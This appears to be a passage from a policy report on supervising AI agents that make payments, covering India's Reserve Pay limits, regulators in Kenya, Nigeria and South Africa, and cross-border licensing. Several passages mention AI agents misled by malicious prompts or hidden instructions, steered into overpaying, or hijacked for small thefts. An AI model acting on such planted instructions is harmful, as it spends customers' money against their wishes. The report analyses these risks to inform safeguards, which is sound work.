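The RBI has meanwhile proposed new protections for digital payments in general. Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026) reports that a draft of 23 November would let customers set transaction limits and use a "Stop Switch" to block money from leaving their accounts. Customers could also choose a trusted person who must approve large transfers. The RBI dropped an earlier idea of a compulsory one-hour delay, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) adds that the rules would apply from 2027 and make banks responsible for losses caused by their own negligence.

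A stop switch would help anyone whose AI agent misbehaves, because they could use it without working out which app or shop is at fault. It would need to stop both new payments and collections from existing Reserve Pay blocks. The trusted person would help less, because AI agents will mostly make payments far too small to need a second approval.

### How much a $105 cap can save

The most that customers can lose under a cap is easy to calculate:

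largest possible loss = customers × blocks per customer × amount per block

If a million customers each have one block of $105.44, they can lose at most $105.44 million in total. This holds even if every AI agent fails on the same day, because the banks enforce the limit and the AI model cannot change it.

The real loss would almost certainly be lower. Part of the money would go to honest shops that could take the goods back, and some customers would cancel their blocks once they heard about the problem.

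But the calculation assumes one block per customer, and customers may well have more. *NPCI Circulars*, an AI-generated index of NPCI's rules, gives the limit as ₹10,000 per merchant, with one active block at each. The index comes with a warning to check the original documents, but its account fits the way Reserve Pay ties money to a particular shop. If the index is right, a customer with blocks at a grocer, a pharmacy and a taxi company could have ₹30,000 at risk. UPI Circle allows even larger losses, because its limit renews every month and applies separately to each of up to five devices or pieces of software.

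| What each of a million customers has approved | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| One Reserve Pay block | $105 million per block period |
| Three Reserve Pay blocks | $316 million per block period |
| One AI agent through UPI Circle | $158 million a month |
| Five AI agents through UPI Circle | $791 million a month |

A regulator that copies India's design should cap the total that all of a customer's AI agents can spend, because a limit on each block or each agent does not cap the customer's total exposure. The customer's bank or mobile money provider is best placed to enforce this cap because every payment leaves from there.

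The cap will also come under pressure to rise. In *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments* (2026), Seth describes a household that asks an AI agent to keep its groceries below ₹2,000 a week. At that rate, a ₹10,000 block lasts five weeks. Covering the full 90 days would take about ₹26,000, which would raise the largest possible loss for a million customers to roughly $274 million. Approving a new block every five weeks is a small inconvenience, and it gives the customer a reason to check what the AI agent has been buying.

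A central bank could use the same calculation to decide how much money a firm must set aside, for example in a sandbox trial. A start-up with 10,000 customers and one block each would need about $1.05 million, or insurance for that amount.

### Wrong payments that stay under the cap

A cap limits the harm from an AI agent's mistakes, but not how often it makes them. Seth notes that the agent might still choose a cheaper product that the household does not like, misunderstand "usual groceries", or let an online platform steer it towards something more expensive.

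Suppose an AI agent uses up a ₹10,000 block in ten orders and pays ₹50 too much on each. The customer loses ₹500, or about $5. If this happens to a million customers, together they lose $5.3 million, even though every payment stays within the limits and goes to the right shop. Hardly anyone will file a complaint over ₹50 (about $0.53). The shops or platforms that receive the extra money have a strong incentive to keep collecting it under each new block.

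The problem would not show up in national totals either. UPI averaged 824 million payments a day in November 2026. If AI agents made 1% of them and got one in a thousand wrong, about 8,200 payments a day would be wrong. That is 0.001% of all UPI payments, too few to notice among ordinary monthly changes.

Messages from the bank are of limited help. According to the index of NPCI's rules, banks must notify customers whenever a merchant collects from a Reserve Pay block. Customers who have just paid in a shop know what the message should show, but those whose AI agent orders several times a week may stop reading the messages. A message that reads "₹1,050 paid to grocer" also does not show that the same basket cost ₹1,000 elsewhere.

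Separate codes for AI agents' payments would make it easier to check a random sample of their purchases, as a supervisor could in a sandbox. NPCI, or a central bank with a similar network, could pick 1,000 of these payments each month, ask the customers whether they wanted what they got, and compare the prices with those at other shops. If 1% of all the agents' payments were wrong, about ten of the sample would be. Two or three employees could probably do this by phone.

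## AI agents in payments in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa

By early December 2026, no bank, mobile wallet or card network appears to have opened payments by AI agents to the general public in Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa. None of the three countries has a national plan comparable to India's, where the company that runs UPI had to ask the central bank before AI agents could pay through it.

| Development | Stage in late 2026 | Does it bind AI agents that pay for customers? |
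|---|---|---|
| Kenya's central bank using AI agents in payments | Under consideration | No |
| Kenya's guidance for banks on AI | Apparently still unpublished | Not yet |
| Kenya's new payments law | Draft, with comments due by 9 October | Possibly, depending on the final text |
| Nigerian officials' call to limit AI's access | Advice given at a conference | No |
| Nigeria's standards for automated money-laundering checks | Issued in March 2026 | No, they cover institutions' own systems |
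| Visa's enrolment of South African banks | Under way in June | Only through contracts |

### Kenya goes slowly

Robert Mudida, director of research at the Central Bank of Kenya, said of AI agents, "It has great opportunities but also great dangers, so we are going slowly." He named payments as an area where they could be useful. allAfrica published his remarks on 2 November 2026.

Mudida was talking mainly about the central bank's own operations. He mentioned AI agents alongside more than 300 other possible uses of AI at the bank, including a chatbot that it is testing. His remarks therefore give little idea of how the bank would respond if Safaricom asked to connect AI agents to M-Pesa. Later that month the governor, Kamau Thugge, also presented AI as a tool for the bank's staff, mainly for analysing the economy, according to allAfrica. Experience with AI agents may help staff ask better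 questions about those used by other organisations.

Half of the institutions in a survey published by the Central Bank of Kenya (2025) in July 2025 had adopted AI, according to Sama (2026), in *CBK Report Shows Kenyan Banks Are Quietly Turning Into Fintechs*. But Business Daily's *Most Kenyan banks AI-immature despite adoption, survey shows* reports that 67% were still at an early stage, either only aware of the technology or running small pilots. Business Today's *CBK sets new tone for responsible AI* adds that 93% had asked for formal guidance, and that the central bank was finalising a guidance note. The note does not appear to have come out since. In July 2026 the central bank listed a guidance note on cybersecurity on its website, but apparently none on AI.

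The Central Bank of Kenya (CBK) may have gone further on loans, but it is unclear whether it has issued a binding rule. In September 2026 The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, published *Banks must seek approval before using AI to reject or approve loans*. The same article also appeared under the name of its reporter, Ngugi, as *CBK warns banks against use of AI to reject or approve loans*. The second headline mentions a warning but no duty to seek approval. Either measure would apply to lending, not payments.

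That same month Kevin Mutiso, who chairs an association of digital lenders, was still calling for AI rules within twelve months, with the central bank as lead regulator. In an opinion article on allAfrica, he admits that licensed lenders want higher standards partly for protection from competitors. His most practical proposal is that each lender keep a register of the AI models it uses and name a person responsible for each. Payment companies could do the same at little cost, which would give a small supervisor a contact for each model.

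Other Kenyan authorities have moved faster than the central bank, but their measures address AI in general. *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans’ data* (Ogada, 2026) reports that the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the first national AI policy, which covers banking among many other sectors, both came out in July 2026. A draft Senate bill would make it an offence to develop, deploy or operate "high-risk" AI without a new commission's approval. TechCabal's *Kenya moves to criminalise unapproved “high-risk” AI deployment* (2026) lists credit scoring, biometrics and health diagnostics as the bill's targets. An AI agent that buys groceries might therefore not count as high-risk.

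Polity's *Kenya National Payment System Bill, 2026 proposes comprehensive overhaul* (2026) reports that Kenya's draft payments law would replace the current payments Act. According to a headline on the technology site Techweez, it would force banks and M-Pesa to open their data. Laws of this kind usually let customers share their account data with other companies through an official connection. Kenya could require AI companies to register before using that connection and to use no other, which would give the central bank a list of them. Without these requirements, the law would only make AI agents easier to connect. Many banks already have the technology, since 84% of commercial banks use APIs, the standard way for companies' software to exchange data.

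### Nigeria's officials give advice

Two officials of the Central Bank of Nigeria spoke about AI at a cybersecurity conference on 18 November 2026. The newspaper BusinessDay reported their remarks, and EconoTimes' *CBN Officials Urge Nigerian Banks to Limit AI-Agent Access* (2026) summarised BusinessDay's report the next day. Rakiya Yusuf, who heads payments supervision, said AI should never have "more access, authority, or autonomy than the implementing institutions can safely manage". She also called for tighter access controls, human oversight and tests of how well systems withstand failure.

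EconoTimes acknowledges that no official transcript has confirmed this wording. The other speaker's remarks have some independent support. ThisDay's *CBN, Stakeholders Harp on Collaboration to Drive Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) quotes Blaise Ijebor, the central bank's chief risk officer, apparently at the same event, the annual conference of an information security society in Lagos. He warned that AI was helping people with little technical skill carry out sophisticated attacks, which is a different problem from a customer's AI agent buying the wrong thing.

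Yusuf's principle is good advice, but neither report mentions a binding rule behind it. The principle also concerns "implementing institutions", meaning banks and payment companies that install AI themselves. When a customer brings their own AI, no institution has implemented it, so it is unclear who would have to apply the principle.

Nigeria does have a binding rule on a related subject. BusinessDay reports that a circular of 10 March 2026 ordered all regulated financial institutions to install automated anti-money-laundering systems. The systems must be able to explain why they flagged a payment, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria’s CBN writes AI into its anti-money laundering rules*, and the standards apply to mobile money operators as well as banks. Because these systems monitor for suspicious payments by anyone, they could flag an AI agent that suddenly made fifty transfers, but not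 one that ordered more of a product than its user wanted.

The circular also shows that the central bank can quickly turn a concern about AI into an instruction to every licensed institution. allAfrica reported that Yusuf had warned in September that a weakness in one bank, payment company or technology supplier could spread to others. She could ask for a similar circular on customers' AI agents without waiting for parliament.

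### Visa signs up South African banks

Of the three countries, only South Africa is known to have a card network preparing with local banks for payments by AI agents. *Visa lays groundwork for AI payments in South Africa* (Mazodze, 2026) reported in June that Visa was enrolling local banks, although most consumers did not yet trust AI agents with their money. Enrolment alone does not let customers buy anything.

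*Anticipation mounts for agentic commerce* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports three reasons that Oliver Jenkyn, Visa's president for global markets, gave in July for expecting the technology to take a while. Companies built their websites to attract human shoppers, so AI agents that try to buy the way people do have a "very high" error rate. People also need time to get used to the idea. And the industry has not settled who pays when an AI agent makes a purchase that neither the buyer nor the seller expected. Visa sells an alternative to having AI agents click through websites, so Jenkyn had a reason to stress their errors but less reason to volunteer that liability was unsettled.

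South African regulators have studied AI but do not appear to have made rules for customers' AI agents. In November 2025 the Prudential Authority, which supervises banks, and the Financial Sector Conduct Authority published a joint study of how financial firms use AI. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that includes South Africa, urged banks to rein in AI agents, according to a headline on TechCentral. The board's recommendations do not bind its members, so South African banks would have to follow them only if South African authorities required it.

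### When a bank brings the product

A South African bank that wants to join Visa's programme already holds a licence, so its supervisor can question it before customers get the product. The supervisor can ask where the spending limit is enforced, whether the payment record identifies the AI agent, and who refunds the customer after a mistake. If the answers are poor, the supervisor can tell the bank to wait. A Kenyan mobile money provider would also have to notify the central bank before offering such a product.

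A small authority can also judge an applicant's answers by comparing them with products offered elsewhere. In September 2026 Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore, began offering businesses accounts for their AI agents to hold. Ant verifies each agent, watches what it pays for while the payment is under way, and allows the business to step in. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026), Ant covers all losses when a malicious prompt tricks the agent or the agent misreads an instruction.

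Ant described its guarantee as the only one of its kind, so other companies may be unwilling to match it. The conditions also matter, because if a customer asks for "apples for the week" and gets fifty, Ant could argue that the AI agent interpreted a vague instruction correctly. Still, a supervisor can cite the guarantee when an applicant claims that nobody can insure against an AI agent's mistakes.

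### When a customer connects an assistant

AI agents can also arrive without a local company asking to offer them. A customer in Nairobi, Lagos or Johannesburg can subscribe to a foreign company's general assistant, give it access to a web browser or an online shop, and tell it to buy groceries. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, is available in all three countries. OpenAI often releases new functions in some countries first, so a version that can shop in the United States may not be able to do so everywhere. But an assistant that can operate a browser needs no special arrangement with a Kenyan shop or bank.

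How much the assistant can do depends on how the customer pays.

- **A card saved at a shop.** The assistant fills the basket and presses the button to buy, and the shop charges the card. The bank may never learn that software chose the goods.
- **A bank's website.** The assistant logs in with the customer's password and makes a transfer. The bank may notice an unfamiliar computer, but it sees the right password.
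- **Mobile money.** The assistant places the order, but the customer still has to enter a PIN, unless they have given the assistant the PIN or control of the phone.

Mobile money customers are better protected than people who save their cards online. The protection weakens if a wallet offers a card number for internet shopping, because an AI assistant can then use the wallet like any other card. A security code sent by text helps only if the assistant cannot read the customer's messages.

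Banks are poorly prepared for AI agents that make payments. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports that two industry leaders at a US banking conference said fraud and identity checks were not built for software acting as the customer. These checks mostly try to establish whether the customer or a thief is using the account, so they may mistake an AI agent for either one.

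| | Bank or card network brings the product | Customer connects an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks for permission | The bank | Nobody |
| How the payment looks to the bank | It can carry a code for AI agents | Usually like the customer's own |
| Who holds the customer's instruction | The bank or its partners | The foreign company |
| What the supervisor can stop | The whole product | Payments from licensed accounts, but not the assistant |
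| Who probably bears a loss | Whoever the contract names | The customer |

Each institution holds only part of the record a supervisor needs. The bank has the amount, payee and time of the payment, and the shop has the contents of the basket. The foreign company has the customer's request and the version of the model that answered it, but it may not reply to a supervisor's letter. It has no local licence, and it probably does not need a payment licence because it never holds the customer's money. Data protection law may apply to it, though Kenya's experience with Worldcoin suggests that enforcement would be slow.

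Customers can see more of what happened with a payment than anyone else involved, but they are in the weakest position in a dispute. In Kenya, a provider's contract can exclude liability for instructions that appear to come from the legitimate customer, as they would if an AI assistant logged in with the customer's password. The Central Bank of Nigeria has released draft rules on refunds for people tricked into paying, but these might not cover someone whose software was tricked.

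### What to require of banks and wallets

A supervisor could tell banks to detect AI agents and block them. But this would catch many ordinary customers, because at first AI agents would make very few of the payments. The share of blocked payments that really came from AI agents would be:

share = (a × d) ÷ (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

Suppose AI agents make 1% of a million daily payments, and a bank detects and blocks 90% of these but also wrongly blocks 2% of the payments that people make themselves. It would block 9,000 payments by AI agents and 19,800 by people, so only 31% of the blocked payments would come from AI agents. If AI agents made 10% of payments, that share would rise to 83%. The error rates are invented to illustrate why blocking would do the most damage to ordinary customers while AI agents are still rare.

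Spending limits work better because the bank does not have to know whether the customer, a thief or an AI assistant is paying. It could ask for a PIN whenever a customer's online payments for the day pass a certain total, or when money first goes to a new payee. Customers would find this slightly annoying, so the limit should be high enough for a normal day's shopping.

Banks and wallets could also offer assistants an official connection, with its own limit and a button to switch it off. This would be safer than sharing a password, and the supervisor could count the payments made through it. Some foreign companies would ignore the connection, but others would probably use it because AI agents make errors on ordinary websites at a rate Jenkyn calls "very high", which is a problem for those companies too.

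How easily a supervisor can impose such rules depends on the market. In Kenya, M-Pesa holds 88.8% of mobile money accounts, according to Techweez, so an instruction to its operator, Safaricom, would cover most of them. Nigeria's central bank would have to instruct many banks and payment companies at once, as it did on preventing money laundering. In South Africa, supervisors could require the banks joining Visa's programme to apply the same limits to saved cards, which assistants can use without joining any programme.

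The cheapest measure is to add a question to the complaint form about whether an AI assistant made or helped with the payment. Customers won't always know or admit it, but neither the central banks nor the licensed companies have a better way to learn that customers have started using assistants for payments. One employee could read the answers each month.

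## How weak oversight in one country reaches others

A question on a complaint form helps only if the complaint reaches an authority that can act on it. Payment companies are often licensed in one country and have many customers in others, so a supervisor's mistake can harm people abroad. There seems to be no documented case involving AI payment agents yet, so anyone judging the risk has to infer it from crypto firms, a Cambodian payments group and the history of mobile money.

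### A Maltese licence for the whole EU

Under the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), a crypto firm licensed by one national authority can serve customers in every member state, an arrangement called licence passporting. Firms have had to apply since January 2025, though countries could let existing firms keep operating without a licence for up to 18 months.

Malta approved licence applications quickly. CoinGeek's *EU regulatory review criticizes Malta MiCA licensing process* reports that in June 2025 Reuters quoted an unnamed senior regulator who asked how one of the EU's smallest countries could license so many firms so fast and still check them properly. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, began reviewing one of these licences in April and published its findings on 10 July without naming the firm.

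The Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) had licensed the firm while "several material issues remained unresolved", according to the review (quoted in Low, 2025, *ESMA Peer Review Finds Malta's MFSA Rushed Crypto Firm Authorisation Under MiCA*). The MFSA had not adequately assessed the firm's growth plans, conflicts of interest, governance, computer systems or how it kept customers' assets safe. Some earlier enforcement cases were still open. ESMA also asked why Malta had not used the application to make the firm fix these problems first.

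A supervisor has the most power over a firm just before it opens, because a firm that wants a licence will usually fix what the supervisor tells it to. Kenya's central bank kept some of this power by requiring Safaricom to get approval for each new M-Pesa feature.

ESMA found Malta's authority "fully meeting expectations" on resources and praised its recruitment of crypto specialists. It rated the authority as "largely meeting" expectations on supervision after licensing, but only "partially meeting" them on licensing. Even an authority with enough staff can vet applicants poorly if it rushes.

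In its reply, the MFSA (2025) welcomed the review, promised to adopt the recommendations and said that overall it was "largely meeting expectations". It also cited seven years of experience with crypto firms, more than 200 inspections, 134 enforcement actions and €926,485 in penalties. Those figures appear to cover every kind of firm it supervises, so they are little help in judging its supervision of crypto firms. "Largely meeting expectations" is a fair overall description, but Malta did worst on the task that other EU countries relied on most.

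Malta also had less reason than its neighbours to be strict. It has about 570,000 of the EU's roughly 450 million people, so if a firm's customers were spread evenly across the EU, only about one in 800 would live in Malta, while the licence fees and many of the jobs would stay there. ESMA seems to have recognised part of this problem. According to Hogan Lovells' *MICA CASP authorisations*, it asked all national authorities to consider how customers in other member states can use their rights, and what that means for the authorities' own staffing.

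The risk grows with the number of authorities whose licences are valid everywhere:

chance of at least one weak gatekeeper = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Here n is the number of authorities and q is the chance that any one of them would license a firm it should have refused. If q is 5%, the chance that a bad firm can get a license from at least one authority is about 10% with two authorities and 75% with the EU's 27. If peer reviews cut q to 1%, the chance with 27 authorities falls to 24%. The values of q are invented. The formula assumes that one authority's weakness does not make another's more likely, and that a bad firm can work out where to apply. The second assumption is probably realistic, since lawyers quickly learn which authority is fast.

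### Moving supervision to one authority

In September 2025 France, Italy and Austria called for the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, to take over the supervision of major crypto companies, because countries were applying the new rules differently. Reuters' *Malta's financial regulator opposes push to centralise EU crypto supervision* (2025) reported Malta's objection the next day. BusinessNow.mt's *Too early to centralise crypto supervision at EU level* reported that the Maltese regulator, the MFSA, argued that the rules had been in force for only nine months and that another layer of supervision could harm competitiveness. The argument has continued since.

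| Who | Crypto firms that ESMA should supervise |
|---|---|
| Malta, September 2025 | None |
| France, Italy and Austria, September 2025 | The major ones |
| European Commission, December 2025 | All |
| EU finance ministers, October 2026 | Only the most significant ones working across borders |
| European Central Bank, November 2026 | All, with stricter requirements for the significant ones |

Arendt's *Market Integration Package* summarises the Commission's proposal to take the supervision of crypto firms away from national authorities. Malta would have to give up direct oversight of companies such as Crypto.com and Gemini, according to Bloomberg Government's *'Blockchain Island' Faces Off Against EU Over Crypto Regulation* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026) describes the finance ministers' narrower position,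 which still needs the European Parliament's agreement.

Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, a newsletter from a Brussels public affairs firm, estimates that ten to fifteen crypto firms would move to ESMA supervision. He complains that national authorities could still pause most of ESMA's decisions about them. A country could use a pause to protect residents who are losing money, but also to shield a firm based there.

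In *Fixing European Oversight*, Buttigieg (2026), the MFSA's head of supervision, makes the fullest case against centralising. He argues that national authorities know their own markets, and that ESMA can get consistent results without taking over their work. It could collect data centrally, join national inspections, set a minimum level of contact with risky firms and help create "centers of excellence" that share expertise. His own authority would lose powers under the Commission's plan, but these are good ideas for small supervisors anywhere. His confidence in peer review is less convincing, because the review of Malta came after the firm could sell to the whole EU.

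The European Central Bank has also questioned how MiCA identifies significant firms, and its criticism applies well to AI agents. A firm currently qualifies if it averages at least 15 million active users in the EU over a year. According to CryptoDesk's *La BCE veut placer les grandes plateformes crypto sous la supervision* (2026), the bank wants to add transaction volume, cross-border activity and the business of the whole corporate group. If a company had 200,000 business customers and each customer's AI agents made 50 payments a day, it would handle 10 million payments a day but still count as small under a test based on users.

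### Huione and the victims abroad

Huione Group, based in Cambodia, caused harm abroad. According to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, the group included a payment company called Huione Pay, a crypto business, and Haowang Guarantee, an online marketplace that sold tools for scammers, among other things. FinCEN alleges that the group laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025.

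Part of the money came from thefts by North Korean hackers, and part came from scams in which criminals win a stranger's trust online and persuade them to put money into a fake crypto investment. The thefts attracted attention, but Mondaq's *Navigating FinCEN's Actions on Huione Group* puts the sum linked to them at about $37 million, less than 1% of the total. These findings come from a US agency, not a court.

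Someone who loses their savings to such a scam will normally complain to the police or a bank in their own country. The authority best placed to inspect Huione Pay was in Phnom Penh, which would have received few of those complaints. If FinCEN is right about the sums, Cambodia's supervisors either missed the laundering or failed to stop it for more than three years. Several parts of the group were registered outside Cambodia, as FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure regarding Huione Group* (2025) notes, so no single supervisor could easily see all of it.

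In May 2025 FinCEN proposed barring US banks from holding correspondent accounts for Huione, and it made the ban final in October. Foreign financial institutions use correspondent accounts at US banks to make payments in dollars. Without access to such accounts, directly or through another bank, a company struggles to move dollars through the banking system. The rule also requires US institutions to apply special due diligence to guard against indirect access. A small central bank could order its own banks to refuse Huione's payments, but it could not cut the group off from the dollar, the world's main trading currency.

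The ban does not seem to have ended the business. FinCEN later proposed to extend it to H-Pay Service PLC, another Cambodian company, and to any successor, to stop Huione from getting around it. There appears to be no public estimate of how much of the $95 million a month moved to H-Pay, went to other launderers or stopped. A supervisor that only checks names against a list will miss a company that changes its name until the list is updated, so it also needs to watch for payments that follow the old company's pattern.

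For AI agents, the most likely equivalent is theft in small amounts. A criminal who hijacks 50,000 AI agents and takes $20 from each would collect $1 million. If the victims are spread equally across ten countries, each country loses $100,000 in payments that hardly any bank would investigate. The criminal would still need a way to receive the money, and a payment company that does not check its merchants would provide one. This scenario is an inference, but its parts have precedents in Huione and in the hidden instructions that already mislead AI models.

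India's rules for software on UPI Circle block this route by allowing payments only to merchants in India. Other countries could do the same using few of the supervisor's resources. Customers would no longer be able to use AI agents at honest foreign shops, so a better version might let the agent fill a basket at a foreign shop but require the customer to enter a PIN before payment.

### Copying Kenya's rules

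Weak oversight also spreads when regulators copy each other's rules. The Alliance for Financial Inclusion published its study of M-Pesa in 2010, when few countries had much experience with mobile money. Officials elsewhere could read how Kenya had overseen the service with a letter, a trust account and regular meetings. But the study mentioned no independent test of the software, so regulators who followed Kenya's example could easily have left one out too.

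The GSMA promoted the parts that suited its mobile operators, such as letting telecoms companies lead and leaving interoperability to the market. The World Bank's staged plan for Somalia was more cautious. Nigeria had access to much the same evidence but did not let telecoms companies lead.

It is hard to prove that a given rule came from Kenya, because officials took advice from several places and some rules are fairly obvious. But Somalia's 2019 regulations show which safeguards are easy to adopt from elsewhere.

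| Safeguard | Kenya | Somalia's 2019 regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' money | Trust account that matches balances, no lending | Bank accounts that match balances, no lending |
| Cash agents | Exclusive contracts allowed until 2014 | Free to work for several providers |
| Checks before approval | Six months of questions and a demonstration | A sworn statement, which the central bank may check after granting the licence |
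| Monitoring | Monthly returns, regular meetings, approval of new features | Real-time access to the provider's systems |

Somalia's central bank adopted the safeguards that could be stated briefly, and it avoided Kenya's mistake on cash agents. It did not reproduce the months of questions before launch, which need staff. However, its largest providers had already been running for years, so it was too late to check them before they opened. In both Somalia and Malta, the drawback of checking a firm after licensing it is that the firm already has the licence it wanted.

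India could become the next model, as Grant expects. Another central bank could easily copy the ₹10,000 limit on a Reserve Pay block. Copying the planned register of AI agents would be much harder without a national payment network that can disconnect them. Other countries can't yet copy India's rules on who pays for an AI agent's mistake, because India had not published them by early December 2026. A country that adopted only the limit would probably lack such rules, which seem to be what delayed India's plan.

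### What Ghana and Rwanda have agreed

The central banks of Ghana and Rwanda signed a memorandum of understanding on licence passporting on 25 February 2025. GFTN's *Ghana and Rwanda to Implement Africa's First Fintech License Passport Framework* (2025) reports that the two banks would also explore links between their countries' payment services. GFTN, a network that promotes financial technology, is a partner in the project, along with the Pan-African Payment and Settlement System.

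Ghana and Rwanda aim to let a company licensed by either central bank operate in both countries without "duplicate licensing processes", according to Ghana News Agency's *Ghana and Rwanda sign MoU to implement cross border payment system* (2025). Citi Newsroom (2025) reported that companies would face "minimal additional regulatory requirements". It is unclear from these phrases which requirements would remain.

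The passport between Ghana and Rwanda does not seem to be in use. Finance in Africa's *Fintech passport* says in its headline that a Ghanaian licence "now works" in Rwanda, but Chambers and Partners, which publishes legal guides, found that the Bank of Ghana had not released the detailed framework. No company was known to have entered Ghana on a Rwandan licence. The guide was written when Ghana still expected to pass its virtual assets law in 2026, but no framework appears to have come out since. The headline was premature, because a memorandum of understanding usually records what two authorities intend and does not bind companies or courts.

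The two central banks also do not appear to have published anything on which of them would act if a company failed. The delay at least gives them time to decide this before anyone depends on the answer.

Suppose a Ghanaian company offers Rwandans a wallet with an AI agent, and a model update makes the agent misread orders in Kinyarwanda. A trial in Ghana would not reveal the fault, because few customers there speak the language. Rwandan customers would complain to the National Bank of Rwanda, but the company's licence, staff and records would be in Accra. If only the Bank of Ghana could stop the service, Rwandans would have to wait for the National Bank of Rwanda to persuade it to act.

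The framework could avoid this by dividing the work according to what each authority can see.

| Task | Who should do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the owners, finances and system design | Ghana | The company and its records are there |
| Testing orders in local languages | Rwanda | Its staff can judge the results |
| Holding Rwandan customers' money | A trust account in Rwanda | Rwandan courts can reach it |
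| Receiving notice of model updates | Both | A fault may appear in only one country |
| Stopping payments in Rwanda | Either | The first to notice should not need permission |
| Withdrawing the licence | Ghana, after hearing Rwanda | It affects customers in both countries |

The power to stop payments matters most. Rwanda's central bank might use it to protect a local competitor, so the framework could make each stop expire after, say, 30 days unless the bank published its reasons. The risk of such misuse is smaller than the risk of leaving Rwandans exposed to a known fault.

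None of this would apply when a customer connects a foreign assistant that has no local licence, so a passport would help only with companies that apply for one.

### The case for sharing supervision

Separate national rules can also make it expensive for a company to operate in several countries. *Paid-up or priced out* (Nwosu, 2026) reports that Kenya's draft payments law would require some payment companies to hold capital of up to KSh 250 million ($1.93 million). Somalia already requires $2 million. A company that had to meet both requirements in full would need almost $4 million before serving its first customer. Safaricom could easily raise that much, but a start-up with a safer product might not be able to. Because the capital gives customers some protection if a company fails, a shared licence should reduce the duplication but still require companies to hold capital.

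Small countries have a further reason to act together. A foreign AI developer may ignore conditions set by the central bank of a country with a few million payment customers, and not offer its service there. It would find the same conditions harder to ignore if several countries adopted them. The Council of the EU notes that the Commission similarly hopes common supervision in Europe would remove barriers and spare companies from dealing with the same questions in every country.

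Eight West African countries already pool supervision through a common central bank, which licenses electronic money companies in all of them. But these countries also share a currency, the CFA franc, and a treaty, while Ghana and Rwanda share neither. Kenya's capital markets regulator allows a more modest version, the mutual recognition of sandboxes.

Examining AI agents jointly could save a lot of staff time. If five central banks each had four payment specialists, and examining one agent took a specialist three months, five separate examinations of the same agent would take 15 months of work. That is a quarter of the 20 specialists' combined time over three months. A joint team could examine the agent once, with three months of work, and the five banks could share the salary of an AI expert that none of them could afford alone.

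But a joint team's mistake reaches all five countries. In another invented example, any team has a 30% chance of missing a serious fault. Two independent examinations by different central banks, which would take six months of work, would both miss it 9% of the time, and five would all miss it about 0.2% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the second examination. Real teams would do worse than these figures because they read the same documents from the company.

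The second examination helps only if both teams must agree before the company gets its licence. Otherwise the company can use the more favourable report to get licensed, much as a crypto firm can choose where in the EU to apply.

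## Whether permission before regulation suits AI agents

Kenya's central bank let M-Pesa operate before detailed rules existed. A central bank must decide whether to do the same for AI payment agents, which differ from M-Pesa in several ways that affect the decision.

| Feature | M-Pesa in 2007 | AI payment agents |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable applicant | Safaricom, which asked before launching | A bank or wallet provider, or nobody if the customer connects a foreign assistant |
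| Behaviour | Fixed until the central bank approved a new feature | Can vary between identical requests and change when the developer updates the model |
| Customers' money | Pooled in a new trust account | Usually stays in the customer's existing account until payment |
| Size of one error | One transfer of up to KSh 35,000 | Often one small purchase, but the same fault can affect thousands of customers at once |
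| Speed of spread | Slowed by the need to recruit cash agents | Can reach millions of existing customers through an app update |
| Reversibility | Difficult once the recipient had withdrawn the cash | Possible if the shop is honest and the goods are unused |
| Visibility to the supervisor | Monthly figures from one company's system | Looks like any other payment unless it carries a code |
| Data collected | Names, phone numbers and transfers | Possibly also shopping habits and private messages |

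AI agents are easier to supervise in one respect. They can pay from accounts that the central bank already oversees, so it may not need a new way to protect customers' deposits.

How fast AI agents could grow is more worrying. M-Pesa went from 175,000 customers to 8.5 million in 29 months, doubling about every five months, so the central bank received about five monthly returns for each doubling. If an AI agent's users doubled every month, the supervisor would need new figures every six days to watch it as closely.

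M-Pesa also stayed much the same while officials were learning about it. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) argues that financial firms' usual checks on their models, validation before use and periodic reviews afterwards, are inadequate for AI systems that keep changing. The paper is mainly about trading systems that learn continuously. An AI agent that buys groceries is more likely to change in steps, so testing it again after each update would partly meet the objection. The paper also calls for regulators to run their own monitoring software across the whole industry, which is well beyond the means of an authority with four payment specialists.

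### Permission with conditions, or safeguards first

The case for conditional permission is that officials are bad at predicting new markets. Ghanaian officials wrote their 2008 guidelines before they had seen much mobile money, and the guidelines gave companies little reason to invest. A central bank that lets a small AI service start can see which mistakes actually happen and write rules about those.

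Permission before regulation works only if somebody notices the mistakes. Kenya's central bank went 21 months without regular information on complaints about M-Pesa, but M-Pesa's customers could at least tell when a transfer had not arrived. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people whose AI agents got them worse prices did not notice. Customers are unlikely to report losses they haven't noticed, so a central bank could watch a service like that for two years and learn very little.

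Robin Newnham of the Alliance for Financial Inclusion (AFI) expects complaints and compensation to work less well with AI agents, and therefore wants more safeguards before launch. Regulators already act in advance to prevent bank failures. After the global financial crisis, for example, they strengthened the rules on how much capital banks must hold. Newnham's suggestions include independent validation of AI models, monitoring for gradual changes in their behaviour, and procedures that pass important decisions to a person. Of 14 banks surveyed by Malaysia's central bank, 11 already checked their models in roughly this way.

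These safeguards take skill to supervise. A central bank can easily require independent validation, but it then needs staff who can read the report and recognise a bad one. Malaysian banks have risk departments, while a start-up with a mobile wallet may have nobody to carry out the safeguards. Newnham accepts that capacity matters and proposes a "minimum viable" set of controls, which each authority would scale and phase in according to what it can manage.

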